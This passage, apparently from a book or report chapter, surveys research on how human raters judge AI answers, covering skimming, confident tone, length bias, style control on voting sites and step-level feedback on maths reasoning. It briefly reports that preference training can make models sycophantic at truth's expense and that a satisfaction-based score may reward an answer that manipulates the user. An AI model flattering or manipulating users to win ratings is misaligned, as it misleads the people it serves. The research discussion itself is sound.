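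If that result is roughly typical, it limits how much agreement to expect between raters. Much of the disagreement that looks like differences in taste may come from individual raters' uncertainty, which leads the same person to judge differently on different days.

### Reading two answers

Part of that variation may come from what raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded this by blurring the text on the screen and having raters move the mouse over the words to reveal them. The method is cheaper than eye tracking and, according to earlier psychological research, gives comparable results. The 300 raters, recruited online, judged 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, with three raters for each pair.

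Raters seldom skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as they read on, especially in the answer they later rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of a rejected answer and 16 of a chosen one. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters recognise the weaker answer early and stop giving it their attention.

Raters went back to reread something in 54 percent of trials, most often the answer they eventually chose. Among those who reread anything, 74 percent looked at their chosen answer last. They seem to have been confirming a choice more than reconsidering the other answer. They reread the prompt in only about a quarter of trials, which is a little worrying because the task depends on working out what the user wanted.

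For task designers, this means the beginning and end of an answer probably don't count equally. A rater who dislikes "Great question!" may settle on a rating before reaching the arithmetic. A useful caveat in the final sentence may not raise the rating if the rater has stopped reading by then. The study didn't test either case, and its participants read through a moving window, which some of them complained was slower and less natural than ordinary reading.

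Agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.25, and raters chose the same answer 59 percent of the time. De Langis and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues had reported 63 percent for the original Anthropic data. Raters who reread were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two answers or read slowly were more likely to disagree, perhaps because they were hesitating. The share of words that raters read made no measurable difference to agreement, so skimming may be less harmful than it sounds, at least when one answer is plainly worse.

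### The reasons raters give

NVIDIA asked its raters to justify each preference in writing, and they typically wrote about four sentences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify which qualities were discussed in 6,618 of these justifications, one for each pair of answers. The model found that 77.5 percent discussed helpfulness, 61.4 percent correctness, 30.3 percent coherence, 23.6 percent verbosity and 8.0 percent complexity.

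Wang and colleagues also looked for considerations outside the five scales. "Stylistic" reasons appeared in 5.9 percent of the justifications and "sycophantic" ones in 1.4 percent. Earlier research had found that style and sycophancy substantially affected people's judgements, so the researchers took the low figures as a sign that their guidance had kept raters focused on substance.

The 5.9 percent figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined style. They counted comments on the manner of an answer, such as whether it is friendly, polite, funny, engaging or authoritative, but not comments on formatting or the quality of the writing. The model found comments on how well structured the answers were in 13.5 percent of justifications and on how well written they were in 38.0 percent, but the researchers placed these under coherence and helpfulness. An everyday definition of style would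 include them and give a much higher figure.

The 1.4 percent figure for sycophancy also needs careful interpretation, because most of it consists of comments that an answer matched the prompt's writing style. Only 0.3 percent of justifications discussed whether an answer agreed with views the user had stated. Few people would admit to preferring an answer because it agreed with someone, and most prompts probably contain no opinion to agree with.

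Raters also wrote their justifications knowing which criteria the guidelines rewarded and that reviewers would check their work. A rater who liked an answer because it was confident and friendly could honestly describe it as "more helpful". The justifications are therefore good evidence of what raters considered an acceptable reason, but weaker evidence of what influenced their choices. Researchers have studied those influences through experiments and statistical patterns in the choices.

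### Early experiments on confidence and errors

The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that made more obvious mistakes than current ones. Their findings about the models are out of date, but there is less reason to think that raters have changed.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of online raters score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and going off topic. The answers were 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models and the rest written by people. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, far more than factual errors or misrepresenting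 information in the request did.

It takes a second to notice a refusal and perhaps several minutes to check a fact, so the difference may have more to do with effort than with values. The raters' agreement fits this explanation, at 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors on a measure similar to kappa.

The researchers also included answers to a different prompt as an attention check. Raters correctly marked down the mismatched answer more than 97 percent of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and internal contradictions in it, although the instructions told them to judge facts without regard to the prompt. Once they had decided the answer was bad, they were apparently more willing to find other faults in it. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it makes scores on separate scales less independent than they appear.

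In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the raters. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. When models wrote in their normal tone, the raters reported factual errors at a rate 16.2 percentage points lower than the researchers did. The gap was 5.3 points for cautious answers and 22.3 points for authoritative ones.

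A confident tone made raters more likely to miss errors. The experts were the study's own authors, who knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither point seems enough to explain a fourfold difference in the gap, but both make the exact size of that difference uncertain. Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68, but the direction of the effect is unclear, since a good answer may simply sound more assured.

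In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) prepared deliberately flawed answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji proposed judging qualities such as accuracy separately instead of merging them into one score. They report that this significantly improved evaluations by language models, particularly on factual accuracy. The halo effect described by Hosking and colleagues suggests that the benefit may be smaller when people are the judges.

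*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), is the third well-known study from this period. NVIDIA later took from it the list of factors to look for in its raters' justifications, and Wang and colleagues cite it, among other research, for the effect of style and sycophancy on people's judgements. Hosking and colleagues summarise another of its findings, that optimising a model for people's preferences can make it more sycophantic at the expense of truthfulness. By contrast, only 0.3 percent of the NVIDIA justifications mention agreeing with the user. This difference shows why a developer shouldn't rely on stated reasons alone, though it doesn't prove that NVIDIA's raters were unaware of their own motives, because the two groups judged different answers under different instructions.

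### Patterns in what raters choose

These studies all tested for a suspected influence, such as confidence or flattery. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried to find the relevant features without naming them in advance. They applied their method, first published in October 2025, to seven public datasets of comparisons.

The method converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis", and a second model checks the description on new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's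 chance of winning, with the difference in word count held constant.

The researchers removed mathematics, coding and other prompts with an objectively correct answer because they expected correctness to dominate raters' choices on those prompts. The study is therefore mostly about qualities other than correctness.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
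| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

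Formatting has some of the largest effects on raters' choices. Raters across the datasets prefer structured layouts and direct, relevant answers, but their preferences about tone differ greatly from one dataset to another. Users of LMArena, a public site where people vote on anonymous models, strongly favour an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM is a preference against it. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and hurt it in Anthropic's data. Many developers pool several datasets, which means they train the reward model on conflicting preferences.

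Raters within a single dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, the choice between paragraphs and bullet points divided raters more than any other feature. Most preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs.

These effects are correlations, so the reasons inferred from them can also be wrong, and researchers have to read the answers to check. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The raters probably weren't indifferent to the environment, since 75 percent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Similarly, some of the apparent effect of bullet points might come from the better-organised content that tends to accompany them.

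The reasons raters give partly overlap with those inferred from their choices. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method had found for the same pairs. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4 percent of cases. The chance rate, measured with four inactive features picked at random, was 33.3 percent. Raters evidently have some insight into their own choices, but about two-fifths of the explanations matched none of the active features.

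The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. NVIDIA counted how often raters mentioned a quality, while Movva and colleagues estimated how much a feature shifted the result. A friendly tone could slightly sway raters in thousands of comparisons without any of them mentioning it.

### Pay and incentives

Working conditions give raters reasons to take shortcuts. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons averaging 356 words each, which is more than 3,500 words of reading, not counting the instructions. Because the fee was fixed, anyone who skimmed earned more per hour. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes better terms, at $14 an hour, but its researchers still excluded 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

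Citing earlier research on crowd work, Hosking and colleagues say that raters look for ways to make a task easier, and so rely more on superficial properties such as fluency than on those that take effort to check. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA tried to make the task easier by showing raters two answers to each prompt instead of four. It also filtered out prompts containing code because its raters lacked the expertise to judge them.

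If a company controls quality by discarding the work of raters who often disagree with the others, a rater who wants to stay on the project does best to predict the majority's choice. Usually that will match the rater's honest opinion. But if a rater prefers one answer and suspects that colleagues will choose another with headings and bold text, the safe choice is to go along with them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

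### Whether training and clear instructions help

Defenders of human feedback reasonably answer most of this criticism by saying that many of the worst results come from anonymous crowd workers with vague instructions, and that serious developers hire better raters and train them. Hosking and colleagues themselves suggest that training raters and rewarding them properly, or carefully combining several raters' judgements, could reduce the problems they found.

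NVIDIA's data offers some support. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the first HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues think this is because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, so their helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. Taken at face value, the correlations suggest that these raters cared about correctness far more than Hosking's did.

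A halo effect would also produce a correlation that high. If raters form one impression of an answer and record it under both headings, the two scores will rise and fall together whether or not anybody checked the facts. The guidelines also define correctness to include completeness, so the correctness score already covers some of what a reader would call helpfulness. I suspect the guidance did help, because NVIDIA told raters to search the internet when unsure, at least for the comparisons, but the 0.943 correlation isn't clear evidence that it did.

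The agreement figures are less encouraging.

| Raters and instructions | Task | Kappa before discarding | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: 33 raters, generic instructions | Scores | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: 33 raters, generic instructions | Comparisons | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| NVIDIA: about 1,000 raters, detailed guidelines | Helpfulness scores | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| NVIDIA: detailed guidelines | Comparisons | 0.489 | 0.878 |

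Before any data is discarded, professional raters with detailed guidelines agree hardly more than raters from a university course who had an hour's training and no definition of quality. The comparison is rough. Half of the material that Dsouza and Kovatchev used came from Anthropic's data on harmful requests, where agreement is easier because one answer may be plainly unacceptable. NVIDIA's first figure for helpfulness also predates its clarifications. Still, if good instructions alone made a large difference, one would expect to see more of it in the third column.

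Even high agreement wouldn't show that the raters are right, because kappa measures only whether they agree. Having several raters helps with random mistakes, such as those caused by a missed line or a moment of boredom, because these tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help with mistakes that all the raters make. If a confident tone leads all three raters to overlook the same error, they will agree perfectly, and a filter that keeps the most consistent labels will keep their wrong label.

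Expertise helps raters check facts. The experts in Hosking's study found many errors that the crowd had missed, and a developer who pays for expert checking should get more accurate labels. Expertise is less useful for judging presentation, because there is often no fact to find out. A professor of mathematics is no better placed than anyone else to judge how much working the shirt answer needs. A company can get raters to agree by adopting a convention, as NVIDIA did when it told them to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, but that agreement reflects the company's decision about what to reward.

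## How raters judge length and concision

When two answers are both correct, people choose the longer one somewhat more often, which can be reasonable. Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. "About a week" is correct. A longer answer might usefully add that you should throw away eggs left out for more than two hours. Another might add only that eggs are a popular and nutritious food, which doesn't help the user. A rater might prefer either of these to the short answer, but a developer would only want a model to learn from the first preference.

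### Why a longer answer might win

Raters may prefer a longer answer because it contains more that the user needs. It may also look more thorough, especially to a rater who is skimming. Or the length may be a coincidence. If better models also tend to write more, their longer answers will win because they are more accurate. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different results in controlled comparisons.

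| Reason the longer answer wins | If the same model wrote both answers | If the extra text is padding |
|---|---|---|
| It contains more that is useful | It still wins | It stops winning |
| It looks more thorough | It still wins | It still wins |
| A stronger model wrote it | It stops winning | Padding doesn't help |

Researchers can easily have the same model write both answers. Testing the effect of padding is harder, because someone has to decide which sentences are padding, and that is the judgement in dispute. Researchers can also make raters read more carefully. If raters prefer longer answers because they skim, this should weaken the preference.

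In Wu and Aji's experiment, raters marked down answers that were too short more than answers with factual errors. An answer that is too short usually leaves something out, so the result fits both of the first two explanations in the table.

### Correlations in NVIDIA's data

NVIDIA's raters scored helpfulness and verbosity separately, so we can check whether the two scores rise together. A correlation of 1 would mean they rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean they have no straight-line relationship.

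| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of helpfulness with rated verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with length in characters | 0.1951 | 0.0845 |
| Average length in characters | 497 | 1,493 |
| Average verbosity score, from 0 to 4 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

These correlations are weak. Helpfulness and verbosity share about 6.5 percent of their variation in HelpSteer and 0.4 percent in HelpSteer2 (the square of each correlation). The correlation between length and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, combined with the spread of the scores, implies that an answer 1,000 characters longer would on average score about a tenth of a point higher for helpfulness.

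Differences in author strength can't explain the HelpSteer correlation, because a single NVIDIA model wrote all the answers. In HelpSteer2, the two answers to each prompt always came from different sources, which included models of very different sizes and, for 5.9 percent of answers, people. If the stronger models had also written longer answers, that would have raised the correlation, yet it is lower than in HelpSteer.

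Wang and colleagues take the drop to mean that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 raters less, which they welcome because a reward model trained on these scores is less likely to associate length with helpfulness. The raters may well have improved, but the answers also changed. An extra sentence probably added less in HelpSteer2, where the average answer was three times as long, than in HelpSteer, where most answers were terse and more likely to be missing something. NVIDIA also generated some of the HelpSteer2 answers with randomly chosen style settings, which would weaken any natural link between length and quality.

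For the original HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues also ran a regression that predicted helpfulness from the other four scores. Those scores accounted for 73 percent of the variation in helpfulness, and verbosity made a statistically significant contribution even with correctness, coherence and complexity included. With more than 37,000 answers, though, even a very small contribution can be statistically significant.

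### How a weak correlation can hide a strong preference

Length may matter a lot when a rater compares two similar answers, even if the correlation is only 0.06. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, 80 contain one wrong answer, which raters always reject and which is the longer one half the time. In the other 20, both answers are correct and raters always choose the longer one. The longer answer therefore wins 40 of the first 80 pairs and all of the other 20, for a total of 60. The correlation between being longer and winning is only 0.2, even though length decides every pair in which both answers are correct.

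Pooling different prompts can hide the effect too. Suppose two answers to the egg question have 20 and 40 words and score 3 and 4 for helpfulness, while two answers to a request for a tax plan have 400 and 600 words and score 1 and 2. The longer answer scores higher for each prompt. But across all four answers, the correlation between length and helpfulness is about −0.76, because the answers to the harder prompt are longer and less helpful.

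A correlation also measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. If helpfulness rises as answers go from terse to complete and then falls as they begin to ramble, the rise and fall can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero.

The same caution applies to averages from comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic published with its first RLHF study. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. The average difference was just under three words.

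Those averages probably include some or all of the conversation before the final answer, since NVIDIA's researchers had put the average response in the same dataset at 311 characters. The earlier conversation is the same for both answers, so it wouldn't affect the 16-character gap. But that gap is about 5 percent of a 311-character response, compared with less than 2 percent of 940 characters. The dataset also includes many harmful requests, for which raters may prefer a brief refusal to a long answer that complies. Such cases would offset a preference for longer answers elsewhere.

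Oprea and Bâra also gave a reward model the length of each answer as a separate input alongside the text. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer rose from 72 to 75 percent. The gain is modest, but larger than one might expect from an average length gap of three words. Oprea and Bâra suggest that features with little effect by themselves can still help a model when it combines them with the rest of the answer.

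### Reversing the length of legal answers

A more direct test is to change which answer is longer and see whether people change their minds. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) did this for legal writing with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey and included drafting counter-arguments to a summary judgment brief and preparing a checklist for an underwritten offering.

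Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers, so differences in strength between models could not affect the results. The researchers created three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate, by telling the model to show more or less of six traits, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Lawyers who compared two answers preferred the higher-level one 66.9 percent of the time.

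But the answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of those comparisons. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, so the original data could not show whether the lawyers were recognising better analysis or choosing the longer document.

The researchers therefore kept each excellent answer and had the model lengthen the intermediate answer paired with it. They aimed to make it longer than the excellent answer by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new intermediate answer would have about 1,500. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs, each based on a pair they had judged before.

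| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent answer won when longer | Excellent answer won when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Overall, the excellent answer went from winning comfortably to losing slightly more often than it won. To estimate how much of its original advantage was associated with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model:

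> win rate when longer = 50% + Q + L
>
> win rate when shorter = 50% + Q − L

L is the advantage an answer gets from being longer, and Q is the remaining advantage. L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. Q is their average minus 50, or 7.0 points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so about 66 percent of it was associated with length.

The 66 percent is a rough estimate. The researchers' 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 5.8 to 56.5 percent, so length could account for from under half to nearly all of the advantage. Even that range doesn't allow for similarities between judgements of the same legal task. The model also assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered.

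### Length as quality and length as bias

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the whole 66 percent as bias. Good legal work often covers unusual cases and competing interpretations, which takes space, and a model that has to write 1,500 words instead of 500 may add some useful material. "Intermediate" describes the instruction the model received rather than the quality of its answer, so the longer version may have been better than the original, and a lawyer could have been right to prefer it.

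This is a strong objection, but some of the results are hard to explain by useful content alone. If longer answers generally had more substance, they should have won more often when the difference in length was larger. The researchers divided the original comparisons into four groups by the difference in word count.

| Difference in length | How often lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer |
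|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 64.0% |
| 337–595 words | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 65.7% |

There is no clear trend. Yang and colleagues note that the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. This pattern could arise if raters glanced at the two documents and assumed the longer one was more thorough. It could also arise if extra analysis stops being useful after a certain point, or if the largest length gaps occurred on tasks where quality was harder to judge.

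The lawyers also worked quickly, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. In about half of the original pairs, the longer answer had about 600 or more extra words, which alone would take over two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Every answer appeared in two of the three comparisons for a task, so the lawyers may not have needed to read everything each time. But the researchers acknowledge that part of the speed may have come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

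On balance, the evidence suggests that appearance played some part, but it doesn't show how large a part. A separate group of lawyers could help settle this by counting the sound and relevant points in the original and lengthened answers. If the lengthened answers contained no more of these points, useful content would be a poor explanation for their success. The raters were professionals judging work in their own field, so the results already give some reason to doubt that experience protects raters from the effect.

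### Style control on public voting sites

Websites where the public votes on chatbots face the same difficulty on a larger scale. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now simply Arena, turns its visitors' votes into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and estimates the chance that one beats another:

> chance that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Two equally strong models each have a 50 percent chance of winning.

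LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site's organisers separated style from strength. They added terms to the formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

> chance that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × length difference + c₂ × list difference + …)

LMSYS calculated the length difference as (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B), then normalised it. Length is measured in tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so the same gap counts for more between short answers. A gap of 20 tokens is about 2 percent of the total for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 33 percent for answers of 40 and 20.

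The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, so length doesn't automatically look valuable just because a strong model is wordy. In August 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If the normalisation puts each difference in units of its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56 percent of votes between otherwise equal models. One more unit of any of these formatting features would raise the win rate by less than a percentage point.

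Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out of its regression. The coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so without a control for length, the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length. These figures seem to conflict with the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for heavily formatted answers on the same site, but that study analysed different votes and grouped headings, lists and bold text into one feature. Controlling for the strength of each model may also have reduced the LMSYS estimates.

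The corrections moved some models a long way up or down the ranking.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and style accounted for much of the tie. On a separate ranking for difficult prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh. These models are now old, and the coefficients may have changed since.

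In 2025 Arena extended the method to the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two more corrections in May 2026, both for a new type of vote taken in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival voting site that also adjusts for length and formatting, and for how long an answer takes to load.

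Style control accounts fairly well for the possibility that longer answers win because stronger models write them, but it can't separate useful content from the appearance of thoroughness. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute part of that improvement to length, and so underrate a model whose answers were long because they explained things well. LMSYS described its analysis as observational and hoped to run randomised trials.

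### When people choose the shorter answer

Raters also often favor the shorter answer. In the original legal comparisons, the lawyers chose it about a third of the time, even though it nearly always came from a lower quality level. After the reversal, they chose the shorter, excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time. In HelpSteer2, if the scores roughly followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness would mean that the less verbose of two randomly chosen answers was rated more helpful about 48 percent of the time.

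These figures don't show who wanted a shorter answer or for which prompts. A lawyer may have chosen the shorter document because it was brief, or because the longer one contained a mistake. The dip in the group with the largest differences in length is small enough to be chance, though it might mean that lawyers grew impatient with very long answers.

Length is easiest to judge when the prompt specifies it, because an answer that runs over fails the instruction, however good it is. When the prompt doesn't mention length, the right length depends on the user's purpose, as with the shopper and the pupil in the shirt example.

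Paid raters may underestimate how much someone like the shopper values brevity. They read answers because it is their job and don't have to use the information afterwards, whereas a user may have to search six paragraphs for one figure. Visitors to a voting site are closer to real users because they write their own prompts, but many may be testing the models out of curiosity and have no use for the answer.

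A study could measure this by asking people how much detail they want and what they need it for, then having them choose between a short and a long answer that are equally accurate. If people who asked for only the essentials still chose the long answer, its appearance would be a likely reason. If they chose the short one while paid raters judging the same pair chose the long one, the raters would be misjudging what those users wanted.

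## How raters judge the reasoning shown

Showing the reasoning makes an answer longer. A rater may like the reasoning because the steps are valid, include everything the reader needs, or are easy to follow, or simply because the answer shows some steps. Each of these replies to the shirt question gives the right price but lacks one of those qualities.

| What is missing | Reply |
|---|---|
| Valid steps | "15 percent of $80 is $10, so the new price is $68." |
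| Completeness | "Take the discount off $80 to get $68." |
| Ease of following | "80 × 0.85 = 68" |
| Any steps at all | "$68" |

How easy reasoning is to follow, unlike its validity, depends on the reader. An accountant would read "80 × 0.85" without pausing, while a pupil who has just started learning percentages may wonder where the 0.85 came from.

Numbered steps can make reasoning look sound to a rater who hasn't checked the arithmetic, just as length can make an answer look thorough. Researchers could test this by adding empty steps, such as "Now let us consider the price carefully", to a correct answer and seeing whether raters prefer it to the original.

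### Two errors that cancel

Here is a fifth answer to the shirt question, with steps that look perfectly respectable:

> 1. 10 percent of $80 is $8.
> 2. 5 percent of $80 is $5.
> 3. $8 + $5 = $12.
> 4. $80 − $12 = $68.

Five percent of $80 is actually $4, and 8 plus 5 is 13. The first error adds a dollar to the discount and the second removes it, so the final price is right.

A program that looks for 68 gives this answer full marks. A rater who checks each step accepts line 1 and rejects lines 2 and 3. Line 4 is harder to label because the subtraction is correct but the $12 comes from faulty steps. The developer has to decide whether a label describes the line by itself or the whole solution up to that point.

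These errors don't harm the shopper, but a pupil who learned from line 2 that 5 percent means $5 would miscalculate the price of a $200 coat.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Researchers call a judgement of the final result outcome feedback and a judgement of each step process feedback. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They counted how often a model's final answer was wrong, and had raters count how many of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step.

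Their most outcome-based model was trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned the process-based alternative on solutions written by people, so that it imitated human steps. In both cases the system generated 96 solutions to each problem and selected one, either by majority vote on the final answer or with the help of a reward model.

| Model trained on | Selection by | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps despite a right answer |
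|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two models are almost equally good at reaching correct final answers, but they differ in their reasoning steps. In one solution, which the researchers picked for being especially bad, the model reaches the correct number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

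The figures for wrong steps are less certain than they appear, because raters often disagreed about them. The 19.8 percent is an average across raters. If a mistake counts only when both raters found it, the figure is 7.9 percent, and if one rater is enough, it is 31.7 percent. In nearly a quarter of these solutions, one rater saw a mistake and the other didn't, even though the problems were for schoolchildren. For the model trained on human solutions, the range is 4.8 to 18.0 percent, which overlaps heavily with the 7.9 to 31.7 percent range. The gap between the two models is much clearer in the rows that use a reward model.

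Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the raters' step labels more often (85 percent) than with its own training labels (77 percent). They suspect that it was easier for the model to learn to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. That would explain why a reward model trained without step labels still cut the share of solutions with wrong steps from 11.4 to 4.4 percent.

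They warn against expecting the same result in other domains. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer because errors rarely cancel out, so the final answer is good evidence of whether the steps were right. If the score is based on user satisfaction, an answer may score well because it manipulates the user.

### Marking a solution line by line

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K. Raters saw the problem, a model's solution with one step per line, and the correct final answer, which could help them resolve their own misunderstandings. OpenAI didn't show them a worked solution because it didn't want to bias them towards one method.

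Raters gave each step one of three labels:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets all those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** anything else.

Under these definitions, the first two lines of the six-step shirt answer would probably be neutral, since they only repeat the price and the reduction. The multiplication and the subtraction would be positive. A correct step could still be negative if it contained a calculation that was too hard to check, so the labels combine validity with ease of checking. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe neutral as a label for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. That differs slightly from the definitions above, which would probably also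 make a harmless repetition of the price neutral.

In the main phase of the project, raters stopped marking a solution at the first negative step. A rater looking at the cancelling errors would have marked line 1 positive and line 2 negative, then moved on to another solution, leaving lines 3 and 4 unlabelled. Uesato's raters also looked for the first major mistake, but in that study the researchers labelled that step and every step after it incorrect.

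Stopping at the first mistake saved labour. It also made the comparison with outcome feedback fairer, because both kinds of feedback show that a faulty solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one.

An earlier phase, which produced about 5 percent of the labels, had shown why "correct" was not a sufficient standard. Raters chose among alternative next steps and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many solutions stalled in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

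OpenAI mostly showed raters solutions that its current reward model scored highly but that ended in the wrong answer, because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. Only 13.2 percent of solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer. Raters would seldom have seen a solution that reached the correct answer because two errors cancelled out, although this is where step labels add most to a final-answer check.

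The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying the estimates gives a score for the whole solution:

> solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This formula can favour shorter solutions. If the model is 97 percent sure of every step, a two-step solution scores about 0.94 and a six-step solution about 0.83. Spelling out more of the working can therefore lower the score even if all of it is right, which is the opposite of what happens when raters favour longer answers. But the version that worked best counted neutral steps as positive, so repeating the price of the shirt would barely lower the score if the model was nearly certain it was correct.

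Lightman and colleagues tested whether the scores could pick out correct solutions. Given 100 solutions to each question from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps chose a correct one 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for one trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, but step feedback also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both, with the large reward model supplying the labels in place of people. Lightman and colleagues did not use the labels to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are about selecting good reasoning.

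Uesato's team found little difference in final answers between step feedback and outcome feedback. Lightman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of feedback. In their data, a small number of step labels produced similar results to a large number of outcome labels, and step feedback became more effective than outcome feedback as the number of labels grew.

### Step labels in 2025 and 2026

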